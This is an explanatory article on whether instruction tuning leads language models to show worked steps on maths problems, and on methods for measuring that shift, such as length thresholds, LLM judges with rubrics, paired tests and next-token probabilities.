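# Does instruction tuning make a base model show its working on maths problems, and how is the change measured?

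## What does it mean for a weight update to change how a model answers a maths problem?

A language model can answer a maths problem with just a number or with written steps that lead to it. Which it gives depends on the prompt and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, changes those weights and may make written steps more common, even when nobody designed the training to teach them.

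Suppose a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and then buys 6 more. How many apples does it have? *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows two replies from a language model to this problem. The first gives only an answer, 27, which is wrong. The second subtracts 20 from 23 to get 3, adds 6, and gives the correct answer, 9. The model's weights were the same both times, and only the prompts differed. Both prompts opened with a solved example, but only the prompt for the second reply included the example's steps.

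A *direct answer* gives the final answer with no intermediate steps. A *worked answer*, which most papers call a chain-of-thought answer, contains at least one written step toward the answer that the question does not already state. The steps do not have to be correct. A reply that restates the whole question and then gives only a number is still a direct answer, however long it is.

Models also write steps that nobody requested. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) gave one model a problem about dividing 10 by 2/3 and asked for only the final answer, without any working. The model explained the reciprocal rule anyway. This *unrequested working* is the most interesting case for anyone studying weights, because the prompt did nothing to invite it. A reply to a prompt that asks for the answer alone but leaves the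 model free to write more counts as a *requested direct answer*, even if it contains steps. To get a *forced direct answer*, the researchers wrote the opening of the reply themselves and cut the model off a few words later. With no room for steps, the model got the problem wrong.

The *share of worked answers*, or *s*, is the fraction of a model's replies that show working on a given set of problems. A human reader, another model or a simple length count can classify the replies. The problems usually come from two test sets. GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), has 1,319 test problems in grade-school arithmetic, each taking two to eight steps. MATH-500 has 500 harder problems from maths competitions.

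### From text predictor to assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program uses a selection rule to pick one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the program picks a special stop token or reaches a length limit. The way a reply begins therefore strongly affects what follows. In a problem about a cafeteria's apples, a reply that opens with "The answer is" will probably continue with a number, while one that opens by restating how many apples the cafeteria had may continue with a subtraction.

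Pre-training sets the weights by running this prediction task on trillions of tokens of web pages, books, papers and code, adjusting the weights slightly each time to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it is given, including a question. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that textbooks sometimes show a wrong answer to explain the mistake, so a base model that continues a question with a wrong answer may be reproducing that pattern accurately. They conclude that researchers cannot assume a base model's output is an attempt to answer correctly. The same caution applies to format, because a base model that writes no steps may not be trying to solve the problem.

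*Instruction tuning* keeps the same prediction task but uses different text. Each training example pairs a request with a good response, special markers show where the response begins, and only errors in predicting the response change the weights. If the responses to maths requests contain steps, it is clear why tuning makes steps more probable. It is harder to tell how tuning affects steps when the responses contain none, or when nobody has checked whether they do.

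Released "instruct" models have usually gone through more than instruction tuning. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of post-training, lists the stages for the open model OLMo 2 7B: supervised tuning on example responses, then preference training (which raises the probability of preferred responses over rejected ones), then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Comparing the base model with the final release measures only the combined effect of these stages. Most developers release only those two models, but OLMo's developers also published the checkpoint after each stage, so researchers can see at which stage a behaviour appeared.

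A *weight update* is the difference between a model's weights after a change and before it. If training moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.47, the update for that weight is −0.03, and the full update is the list of all such differences. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, write the reverse operation as

new weights = old weights + λ × update

where λ is a scaling number. With λ = 1 and the original base model as the starting point, the sum simply gives back the tuned model. But the formula works for any model with the same architecture, including one that never went through the training that produced the update.

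A weight update shifts the model's probabilities for every prompt, whereas a prompt affects only one reply. Comparing *s* with and without the update, on the same problems and with the same prompt, shows the update's effect on format.

### Why the steps matter

A model runs the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If it answers a long problem directly, it has to do the whole calculation in one or two of these passes. Writing out the steps loosens this limit because each generated token becomes part of the next input. In the apple problem, once the model has written 23 − 20 = 3, the 3 is part of its input and it only has to add 6.

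Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can perform no more calculations one after another than it has layers unless it writes intermediate tokens. With *T* intermediate tokens, that number can grow to *T*. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer gains little if the number of intermediate steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can carry out step-by-step procedures that it otherwise couldn't, given standard conjectures in complexity theory.

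These proofs concern what a transformer could compute with ideal weights. They do not guarantee that a trained model uses its extra tokens. Wei and colleagues tested whether extra tokens alone are enough by having models write a row of dots before answering, with as many dots as the required equation had characters. Scores were about the same as for direct answers, both in this test and when the models wrote out the reasoning after the answer. So the benefit seems to require writing intermediate results before the answer, as one would expect if the model uses the earlier steps to predict later tokens.

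### The early results

Researchers trained models to show their working before they began prompting them to do so. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate calculations into a "scratchpad" on tasks such as long addition and running computer programs, which greatly improved accuracy. The same year, Cobbe and colleagues tuned a model with 6 billion weights on GSM8K. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when tuned on full solutions, but only 5.2% when tuned to output just the final answer.

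Wei and colleagues then got a similar effect with no training. They used a *few-shot prompt*, which shows the model several solved examples before the real question, and wrote out the steps in eight examples. The gain appeared only in models of around 100 billion weights. Smaller models produced fluent steps that made no sense, and scored worse than when they answered directly.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) found that examples were unnecessary. It added one sentence after the question, "Let's think step by step", and then used a second prompt to extract the final number. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. On two easier sets whose problems do not need several steps, accuracy barely changed or fell slightly. The wording of the added sentence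 mattered a good deal. Accuracy on MultiArith was 57.5% with "Let's think" alone and 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel."

The "GPT-3" in this result was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions, so the jump from 17.7% to 78.7% is not evidence about a base model. The 17.7% also doesn't show how the model behaved without a cue, because the comparison prompt ended in words such as "The answer is", which lead the model to give a number immediately.

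Kojima and colleagues ran the same test on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights and no instruction tuning. Adding a sentence that called for steps to the prompt raised its MultiArith score from 25.5% to 66.1%. A large base model could already produce helpful steps when prompted for them, so instruction tuning did not have to create that ability from nothing. It might instead change whether the model writes the steps without that sentence.

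### Three meanings of "without explicit training"

People say that a model shows its working "without explicit training for that format" and mean quite different things by it.

The strictest reading about data is that the tuning set held no worked answers at all. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that a base model tuned on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem from a title, also followed many other kinds of instruction. If worked maths answers can arise in the same way, tuning on data with no maths steps should still raise *s*. Even then, the model will have met worked solutions in pre-training, which includes textbooks and papers full of them, and Chan and colleagues note that some developers end pre-training with a phase on higher-quality text in areas such as maths. Reinforcement learning is also hard to classify, because a reward for correct final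 answers contains no example of working but will favour working if steps lead to more correct answers.

A looser reading is that the tuning set contained some worked answers, but nobody included them to teach the format. This probably describes many commercial models, though outsiders can rarely check. *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT wrote out steps for most arithmetic problems when given only the question. The researchers suspected that its tuning data contained arithmetic problems with step-by-step instructions, and that the model had memorised the link between the two. They were guessing from the outputs, since they had no access to the data. If they are right, ChatGPT shows its working without being asked because it is imitating its tuning data.

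The remaining reading is that someone changed the weights without any training. Researchers usually do this with a *transferred update*, subtracting a base model's weights from those of its instruct version and adding the difference to another model. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on combining tuned models, reviews several such methods. One of them, Chat Vector, adds the difference to models adapted to a new language or subject. Others transfer it from one version of a model to the next, such as from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. The transfer uses no training examples, but the original instruct model was trained on many, which may well have included worked answers. A transferred update can therefore fit this reading but neither of the readings about data. Editing weights directly, by a rule or at random, avoids that problem.

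A claim that a model's worked steps are surprising is only as strong as the claimant's knowledge of the tuning data. The steps would need an explanation if the model had been tuned on poems, but not if it had been tuned on a million mixed conversations that included a few thousand about maths homework.

### Three questions for the evidence

We can ask whether a weight update changed the format of a model's answers, whether it changed the model's score, and whether the change in format caused the change in score. People often cite a study that addresses one of these questions as evidence on another.

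*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compares base and instruct models by *pass@20*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 20 attempts. On MATH-500, the instruct version of Qwen3-14B trailed its base version by 10.8 points under one marking program and by 0.8 under another, so the choice of marking program can evidently produce most of a gap. The paper does not count how many answers show working or address which part of instruction tuning causes which effect, so it is evidence only about scores.

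*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports the opposite case. When given GSM8K-style problems, a base model with most of a real post-training update added to it wrote long, chat-like reasoning, and 59% of its answers hit the 256-token limit before they finished. The format had clearly changed, but the score was a poor measure of the model's ability because so many answers were incomplete.

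The causal question is the hardest, and a little arithmetic shows why. A model's score is

score = *s* × (accuracy of worked answers) + (1 − *s*) × (accuracy of direct answers)

Suppose a hypothetical model gets 60% of its worked answers right and 20% of its direct ones. If an update raises *s*, the share of answers that show working, from 0.1 to 0.7 and leaves both accuracies unchanged, the score doubles from 24% to 48%, entirely because of the change in format. An update that leaves *s* at 0.1 but makes both kinds of answer 24 percentage points more accurate also gives 48%, so before-and-after scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Measuring *s* as well helps, though an update can easily change both *s* and the accuracies.

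A better test controls the answer format. Researchers can make the model answer directly before and after the update, then prompt both versions to write steps, and check whether the gap in scores remains. If the gap disappears when both versions use the same format, it came from the difference in format. Comparing a single model's worked answers with its direct answers is a poor substitute, because the two sets contain different problems, and Ariel and colleagues found that models tend to write longer replies to harder questions.

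## How can a shift from direct to worked answers be detected in the outputs?

To detect a shift from direct to worked answers, a researcher gives the same problems to a model before and after instruction tuning, using the same prompt and decoding settings (the rule for choosing each token and the limit on length). The researcher then classifies each response as direct or worked and compares the two responses to each problem. This pairing removes the effect of differences in difficulty between problems.

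Greedy decoding, the simplest decoding rule, always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same response each time. When Ariel and colleagues reran five models on MATH-500 with random sampling, the share of long answers changed by less than one percentage point, so the choice of rule probably matters little as long as both versions use the same one. Greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable, though. The same researchers sent 20 prompts twice to Qwen4-Max, a commercial model they could reach only through its provider's interface, and 3 of the 20 got a long answer one time and a short one the other. At that rate, 200 problems would give about 30 mismatched pairs even without an update. Running the unchanged model twice shows how much of this noise to expect.

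### The same prompt for a base model and a tuned one

Giving both versions the same prompt is difficult because instruct models expect a chat template, a set of special markers around the user's request, which a base model may not handle. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote gibberish when its prompts were in chat format. The paper therefore used plain text for the base model and chat format for the instruct model, and it acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effect of post-training with that of the template.

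Using plain text for both versions avoids the problem. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which tests whether models can follow what a character in a story wrongly believes, gave base and tuned models identical prompts for this reason. Plain text may put tuned models at a disadvantage, since they were trained on requests and replies. A follow-up therefore gave the 21 tuned models the same passages as questions in their own templates. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) also used identical prompts, but it gave each base model the prompt written for its trained counterpart, which may put the base model at a disadvantage instead. Plain text seems the better choice for the main comparison of answer format, followed by a check of the tuned version in its chat template, since that is how people will use it.

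A base model may also not answer at all. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 problems from the MATH training set, with no text added to the questions. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. Both it and the Llama model answered more often when a template framed the question as a conversation between a user and an assistant.

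That template also included an instruction to think through the reasoning before answering, and another template in the same tests included "Please reason step by step". Both instructions prompt the working that the researcher hopes to see without prompting. A template that only labels the question and leaves space for a reply is safer, although even ending it with the word "Answer" may push a model towards giving just a number.

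Responses that contain no answer need their own category. In an invented example, a base model answers only 100 of 200 problems and shows working in 40 of those answers. After tuning, it answers all 200 and shows working in 80. The share showing working, *s*, doubles from 0.20 to 0.40 when measured over all responses, but stays at 0.40 when measured over answers alone. Tuning made the model answer more problems without changing how it answers them, so a researcher who counted the non-answers as "direct" would wrongly report a shift in format.

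### Counting tokens, equations and steps

The easiest way to classify a response as direct or worked is by its length. The *long-answer share*, or *w*, is the fraction of responses longer than a fixed limit, such as 16 tokens. Length separates the clear cases well because a bare number takes a few tokens, while a page of algebra takes hundreds.

Length can mislead in both directions. A direct answer is long if it restates the question first, while "23 − 20 + 6 = 9" is short but contains working. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied models told not to reason. They criticise three common shortcuts for detecting reasoning: judging by length, assuming that a model did not reason because its "thinking mode" was off, and looking for the special markers that some models put around their reasoning. They give examples of replies that contained a step leading to the answer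 even though the mode was off, the markers were missing, or the reply was short.

Researchers can also check whether responses get longer as problems require more work. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) used puzzles in which, for example, three people standing in a line swap places up to ten times. They calculated the correlation between response length and the number of changes in the puzzle. For GPT-4o, it was 0.85 when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning and 0.91 when it did, which suggests that the model was writing out the steps in both cases.

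A low correlation doesn't show that working is absent, although a high one can support a claim that it is present. A model that writes two sentences of working for every puzzle, easy or hard, will score near zero. GPT-3.5 scored 0.03 without a request for its reasoning and only 0.04 when the prompt included the request and an example.

Pattern matching searches responses for common signs of working, such as equations. Rezaee and colleagues also used a simple text search to count the arithmetic expressions in each response. GPT-4o wrote nearly as many expressions when it wasn't asked for reasoning as when it was, whereas the other models wrote fewer when they weren't asked. These counts agree with the correlations and are easier to interpret, because an expression such as 5 + 3 − 2 is itself a step.

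But a search for equals signs or numbered lines would miss steps written in ordinary sentences. For example, "After lunch there are 3 apples left, and buying 6 more makes 9" is a complete worked answer to the cafeteria problem.

This probably happened in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026). Jia and Mu wanted to put an error into one step of a model's working and see whether the model followed it, so they needed responses that split neatly into at least three steps. The base version of Gemma-2-9B produced no such responses on 50 GSM8K problems, either with the question alone or after three worked examples in the prompt. Yet it got 50% of the problems right with the question alone and 76% with the examples.

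A model of this size would be unlikely to reach 76% on GSM8K by giving only final answers, since the models that Ariel and colleagues tested averaged about 24% when forced to answer directly. The base model most likely wrote its working in sentences that the step count did not recognise, and Jia and Mu describe the gap between base and tuned Gemma as one of format more than ability. A researcher who used their count to measure *s* would conclude that instruction tuning had introduced worked answers, when it may only have added numbers to the steps.

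Searching for particular words causes similar problems. Jia and Mu first used a rule that treated "wait" or "actually" as a sign that the model had noticed the error they planted. The rule settled only 59% of cases. It went wrong when the planted text contained one of the words, and it missed responses that used the right number without mentioning the error. They replaced the rule with a language model that read each response.

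### Judges with written rubrics

A language model acting as judge can recognise a step in any form, provided that its instructions define one. Lei and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort the text before each final answer under five labels:

- generic or off-topic text, such as "Let me think about this"
- a paraphrase that restates the question or its facts
- a relevant fact or assertion with no inference
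- explicit reasoning, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option
- unclear

An output counts as showing its working if it contains explicit reasoning, even a single shallow step. The judge was not told which model wrote the text or whether the answer was correct. It had to quote the passage that justified its label so that a person could check the decision.

Lei and colleagues use these labels to calculate the answer-only rate, which is the share of responses containing nothing but the answer, and the explicit-inference rate, which is the share containing at least one reasoning step. Any remaining responses contain other text but no reasoning. When Qwen3-32B answered a set of multiple-choice maths questions with its thinking mode off, 10.5% of its responses were answer-only, 87.0% contained a step, and 2.6% added only filler. When this model wrote more than the answer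 to these questions, it therefore almost always included some working.

They also tried a numerical score for how closely the text relates to the question. But a mere paraphrase of the question would score high, so they relied on the judge for conclusions about reasoning.

The wording of the rubric can greatly change the result. Jia and Mu had a judge use four rubrics to label whether the model had ignored or corrected a planted error in the same 15,336 responses, all of which had reached the right answer. The share labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the rubric. Much of the difference seems to come from borderline responses that calculate with the right number but never mention the wrong one. The rubric used for the main results counted these as corrections, whereas two human annotators counted them as ignoring the error.

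Some outputs are hard to classify as direct or worked. A model may copy "23 apples, minus 20" from the question without doing the subtraction, or name the rule for dividing fractions without applying it. It may also give the answer first and explain afterwards. Lei and colleagues normally looked only at text before the answer, while Ariel and colleagues counted a step anywhere in the response. Either choice is reasonable for a study of format alone. If the aim is to explain a change in score, it makes sense to count only steps before the answer, since Wei and colleagues found that reasoning written afterwards did not help.

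Human labels are still the standard for checking a judge. Lei and colleagues sampled 600 responses, of which 198 contained only an answer. Five annotators read the other 402 without seeing the judge's labels. On average, they agreed with the judge 98.8% of the time about whether a response contained explicit reasoning. In Jia and Mu's study, the two annotators agreed with each other on 97.4% of 500 responses, but the original labels matched their consensus on only 76.0%. People can evidently apply a definition consistently while the judge applies a different one, and the researchers would not have known this without human labels.

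### How Ariel and colleagues built and checked their measure

Ariel and colleagues ran the most thorough test of answer length as a stand-in for working. They wanted to measure how much models gain from written reasoning, which requires a baseline without it, and they suspected that the usual baseline contained a good deal of reasoning. They tested 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, on problems that included the whole GSM8K test set and the 398 MATH-500 problems with numeric answers.

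Each model answered every problem in three conditions:

- **Chain of thought.** The prompt included "Let's think step by step".
- **Requested direct answer.** The prompt called for the answer alone, in a box, with a limit of 1,024 tokens.
- **Forced direct answer.** With the same prompt, the researchers supplied the opening of the box and allowed at most 16 more tokens. On GSM8K they also stopped the model as soon as the box closed.

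The early stop is essential because without it a model can still show its working. When Lei and colleagues supplied a similar opening but let the models keep writing, some gave an answer and then explained or revised it, and others put their reasoning inside the box.

Small changes in a prompt can change a model's behaviour, so the researchers ran every condition under 24 prompt templates drawn at random from a larger bank. The templates in the bank varied in their instructions, separators and layout, but not in the problem or the answer format. Some were drawn more than once, so each set of problems had 14 to 18 distinct templates. The wording of the request for the final answer matters especially. When a separate test changed only that sentence, using four versions, *w* varied by at least 0.2 in 13 of the 29 models on GSM8K and in 15 on MATH-500. Anyone comparing a model before and after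 an update should keep that sentence identical, and ideally repeat the comparison with other wordings.

They counted a requested answer as long if it ran past 16 tokens, because that was the limit for forced answers. The limit strongly affects *w*. Averaged over the models on GSM8K, *w* was 73% with a limit of 8 tokens, 43% with 16, 30% with 32 and 21% with 64. A value of *w* is therefore hard to interpret without its limit, and values from studies with different limits are not comparable. The measure does not need many problems. On the maths sets, *w* from 50 problems correlated at 0.99 with *w* from the full run.

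To find out what the long answers contained, the researchers randomly sampled 2,525 requested answers, spread across the models, problem sets and three length bands. The sample also covered BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks, and HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Claude Opus 5 labelled each response as containing intermediate reasoning, extra text or only the answer. The rubric's test for reasoning matched the definition of a worked answer. The judge saw the prompt and the response, but not the correct answer or the model's name.

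| Problem set | Short answers with a step | Long answers with a step | Share of all answers with a step that were long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1% | 63% | 98% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0% | 44% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 0% | 20% | 100% |

With a threshold of 16 tokens, a length count includes nearly every worked answer, but also many that are not worked. Most of the unworked ones only restated the question or added a remark. On HotpotQA, many correct answers are long names, so length is almost useless for detecting reasoning there. *w* is generally an upper estimate of *s*, and is much closer to it for maths than for factual questions. Across models, *w* correlated with the judged share of worked answers at 0.84 on GSM8K and 0.87 on MATH-500.

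Two people then labelled 150 of the same answers without seeing the judge's labels or each other's. The judge agreed with one of them on 84% of answers and with the other on 85%, and the two people agreed with each other on 82%. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's κ, which is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.71 and 0.72 between the judge and each person, and 0.67 between the two people. The judge was about as reliable as a human rater, then, but the human raters were not in close agreement themselves. Most of the disputes were over whether a response contained reasoning or merely extra text, which is the distinction that matters most for *s*. The judge was at least consistent: of 150 answers it labelled twice, 99% got the same label.

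These models were all instruction-tuned, and the researchers never compared one with its own base version, so their work validates *w* only for tuned models. Base models may well produce long responses for other reasons. One might answer in three tokens and then, imitating a page of exercises, write out another question. When Ariel and colleagues counted tokens only up to the first complete box, the share of long responses on GSM8K fell slightly, from 43.5% to 39.3%. For a base model that keeps writing after its answer, the same adjustment could remove most of the long responses.

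### Choosing a prompt that leaves room for a change

The prompt has to allow both direct and worked answers, and a small difference in wording can rule one out. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Answer First, Reason Later* with an instruction-tuned diffusion language model, which fills in many blank positions in parallel, whereas an ordinary model writes from left to right. Before their main experiments, they checked how three instructions affected the model's responses to the first 250 GSM8K problems.

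When the model was told to give only the final answer, without any reasoning, none of its responses contained reasoning and their median length was 4 tokens. When it was told only to finish with "The answer is X", 96.4% of responses contained reasoning and the median length was 277 tokens. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the second instruction raised the share to 100% and the median to 284 tokens.

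So a request that fixes only the closing phrase still leaves room for working, even though it looks like a request for a direct answer. If researchers used it to study an update to this model, *s* could rise by at most 3.6 points, and they might wrongly conclude that the update had no effect on format. The strict instruction has the opposite problem, because a model that follows it perfectly before and after an update will show no change, however differently it now answers when the format is left open.

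Ordinary models also react differently to such instructions, so no single wording suits them all. A sensible approach is to try several wordings on a few dozen spare problems with the original model, and to pick at least one that leaves *w* well away from both 0 and 1. Researchers should choose before they look at the updated model's responses, or they may pick the wording that shows the largest effect.

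### A worked example

In an invented example, a researcher gives a model 200 arithmetic problems before and after an update, with the same prompt and greedy decoding, and counts the responses longer than 16 tokens. The count rises from 30 to 150, so *w*, the share of responses above that length, rises from 0.15 to 0.75.

Each share comes from a limited number of problems, so it needs an interval. The Wilson interval for a share *p* out of *n* is

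(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *n* = 200, it runs from 0.11 to 0.21 before the update and from 0.69 to 0.80 after it.

The intervals are far apart, but they treat the two sets of responses as unrelated. Because both versions answered the same problems, the researcher can sort the problems into four groups:

| | Long after the update | Short after the update |
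|---|---|---|
| **Long before the update** | 26 | 4 |
| **Short before the update** | 124 | 46 |

Only the 128 problems whose responses changed length category provide evidence of a shift. If the update had no effect on length, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a fair coin toss. Under that assumption, the exact McNemar test, which Yeom and colleagues use to compare accuracies, gives a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³² for a split at least as uneven as 124 to 4. The rise in *w* is 0.60, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.67.

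This shift is so large that any test would lead to the same conclusion. Pairing matters more when the shift is small. Suppose the number of long answers had risen only from 30 to 42. If 14 problems had changed from short to long and 2 from long to short, the test would give a probability of 0.004, which is good evidence of a shift. If 30 had changed from short to long and 18 from long to short, the totals would be the same, but the probability would be about 0.11 and the rise could easily be noise.

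Extra responses from repeating the comparison under several templates do not count as extra problems. Running 200 problems under 24 templates gives 4,800 pairs, but the 24 responses to the same problem will tend to resemble each other. Researchers usually therefore resample whole problems, keeping all the responses to each problem together, to see how much the result varies.

So far the example shows only that responses got longer. To estimate how many contain working, the researcher needs to know how often long and short responses contain a step:

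*s* = *w* × (share of long responses with a step) + (1 − *w*) × (share of short responses with a step)

With the GSM8K figures from Ariel and colleagues (63% and 1%), *s* would be about 0.10 before the update and 0.48 after it. The rise would then be 0.37, well below the 0.60 estimated from the length count.

But those figures are averages over 29 tuned models, and individual models can differ from them, as Qwen4-Max does. The judge's sample included 80 of its long answers on the two maths sets, and all of them contained a step. If every long answer from the updated model in this example also contained a step, its *s* would be about 0.75.

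An update can also change the share of long responses that contain a step. Suppose that only 10% of the original model's long responses contained a step, because most were run-on text, while nearly all of the updated model's did. Then *s* would rise from about 0.02 to 0.75, more than *w* did. Now suppose instead that the update made the model restate each question politely before giving a number. If only 20% of its long responses contained a step, *s* would be 0.15 after the update, and most of the apparent shift would disappear. The values of *w* are the same in all of these cases, so the researcher has to estimate the correction separately for each version of each model.

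Checking whether length identifies worked answers means judging a random sample of long and short responses from both versions, and having people check some of the labels. With only 400 responses, having the judge read them all makes more sense. The judging by Ariel and colleagues cost $12.64, or about half a cent per answer, so 400 would cost around $2. A length count becomes useful at a larger scale. The same researchers sent more than 550,000 requests to each of six larger models, and judging all of those responses would have been expensive.

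### Measures that need only the next token

A response is the result of a series of choices, and greedy decoding hides how close each choice was. If researchers have access to the model's probabilities, they can look directly at those for the first token of the response. Some tokens usually begin an answer, such as a digit or the opening of a box, and others usually begin an explanation, such as "First", "To" or "Let". Adding up the probabilities in each group gives

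log odds = ln(probability of starting an explanation / probability of starting an answer)

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* uses the same kind of measure to compare two possible answers to a question about a character's beliefs, without generating any text.

The log odds can reveal a shift that does not appear in the responses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an update lowers the probability of starting with an answer from 0.90 to 0.55 and raises the probability of starting with an explanation from 0.05 to 0.40. If most of the answer's probability belongs to one token, greedy decoding will still pick that token, and *w* will not change. But the log odds will rise from −2.9 to −0.3, which shows that the model is now close to changing format.

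The weak point of this method is sorting opening tokens into direct and worked groups, because the same token can begin either kind of answer. "The" could begin "The answer is 9" or "The cafeteria had 23 apples", and a digit could be the answer or the start of "23 − 20 = 3". A model may also answer first and explain later. Researchers can reduce these errors by generating five or ten tokens before classifying the opening, and by checking a sample of full responses to see whether the opening predicts the format.

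The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the update has moved all of the probabilities at once, with no need to group tokens. For one position in the text it is

D = Σ P_after(t) × ln(P_after(t) / P_before(t))

where the sum runs over every token *t* in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two versions give identical probabilities, and it grows as they move apart. Liu and colleagues describe its more common role in reinforcement learning, where it serves as a penalty that stops a model from drifting too far from its starting point.

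The divergence alone cannot show that the format has changed. In the last example, it would be 0.56 if all the probability belonged to single tokens. It would also be 0.56 if the update lowered the probability of "First" from 0.90 to 0.55 and raised that of "To" from 0.05 to 0.40, but the format would not change because both words begin an explanation.

Researchers can find where in a response the base and tuned models differ by feeding both the same text and calculating the divergence between their next-token probabilities at each position. Where the divergence is high, they can look at which tokens gained probability. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) describes a similar comparison by Lin and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning mostly shifted the probabilities of stylistic tokens, such as transitional words, while the knowledge in the responses came from the untuned model.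 Words like "first" and "so" often introduce steps, so a format shift could well show up in these tokens. But they also introduce many sentences that contain no reasoning. A researcher who finds high divergence at "so" therefore still has to generate the rest of the response and read it.

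## Do models show their working unasked after instruction tuning, and did they before?

Instruction-tuned models answer almost every grade-school maths problem with far more than a bare number, unless the prompt tells them not to. The behaviour of base models is harder to establish. Some older ones mostly answered directly, though their less likely replies included worked answers. Some recent ones probably wrote out steps before any instruction tuning.

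### Worked answers hidden behind the first token

The best-known evidence on base models comes from Wang and Zhou (2024), *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, who changed only the decoding, not the weights or the prompt. They put each question after "Q:" and ended the prompt with "A:", because without these labels a base model tends to continue the question. They then took the ten most probable first tokens, rather than only the top one, and continued greedily from each, giving ten replies to every problem.

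In one of their examples, the speaker has 3 apples, Dad has 2 more, and the question is how many they have in total. The most probable first token was "5", which led to the reply "5 apples". After the next most probable, "I", the model wrote that the speaker has 3 apples and Dad has 5, then added them and got 8. The fourth most probable, "You", led to the same steps, while replies beginning with "We" and "The" gave 5 without any working. Branching later in the reply was less useful here, since a reply that began with "5" was unlikely to reach the correct answer.

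Many of the ten replies were wrong, so Wang and Zhou needed a way to pick one without knowing the correct answer. They used the model's confidence in the final number:

confidence = average of (*p*₁ − *p*₂) over the tokens of the answer

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely tokens at each position. In one GSM8K problem, a shopper buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of that price. The greedy reply from PaLM-2 Large, a Google base model, was $60, with a confidence of 0.029. The reply that began with the tenth most likely token included the working and gave the correct answer, $64, with a confidence of 0.994.

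Wang and Zhou read the most confident of ten replies to each of the first 100 GSM8K questions and found that 88% showed working. This figure doesn't measure the model's share of worked answers, *s*, because a user wouldn't normally get the reply chosen this way. Wang and Zhou report only that greedy replies often contained no steps.

Their GSM8K scores show how much the hidden replies were worth:

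| | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Base model, most common answer in ten random samples | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Base model, most confident of ten branches | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| Base model, prompt asking for steps | 17.5% | 75.1% |
| Instruction-tuned version | 31.2% | 67.8% |

Random sampling helped much less than branching because the first token of a sampled reply usually began a direct answer. These base models would therefore rarely have shown their working after "A:" in ordinary use. But PaLM-2 Large scored higher when asked for steps than its tuned version did when not asked, so it could already write good steps before tuning.

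The method worked best on easy problems. When PaLM-2 Large had to track a coin through two possible flips, branching raised its accuracy from 70% to 94%. With four possible flips, accuracy rose only from 48% to 55%. Wang and Zhou found that correct worked replies became rare once a problem needed three or more steps, and they suggest base models can readily produce such replies mainly for the kinds of problem that are common in pre-training.

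### Base models that have already seen solved problems

It is hard to give one figure for how often base models show their working, because a label such as "A:", which stops a base model from continuing the question, may also affect the format of the answer. The training data adds to the difficulty. Developers now put solved problems into pre-training, sometimes in the same question-and-answer form as instruction tuning, so a "base" model may already have had much of the relevant training.

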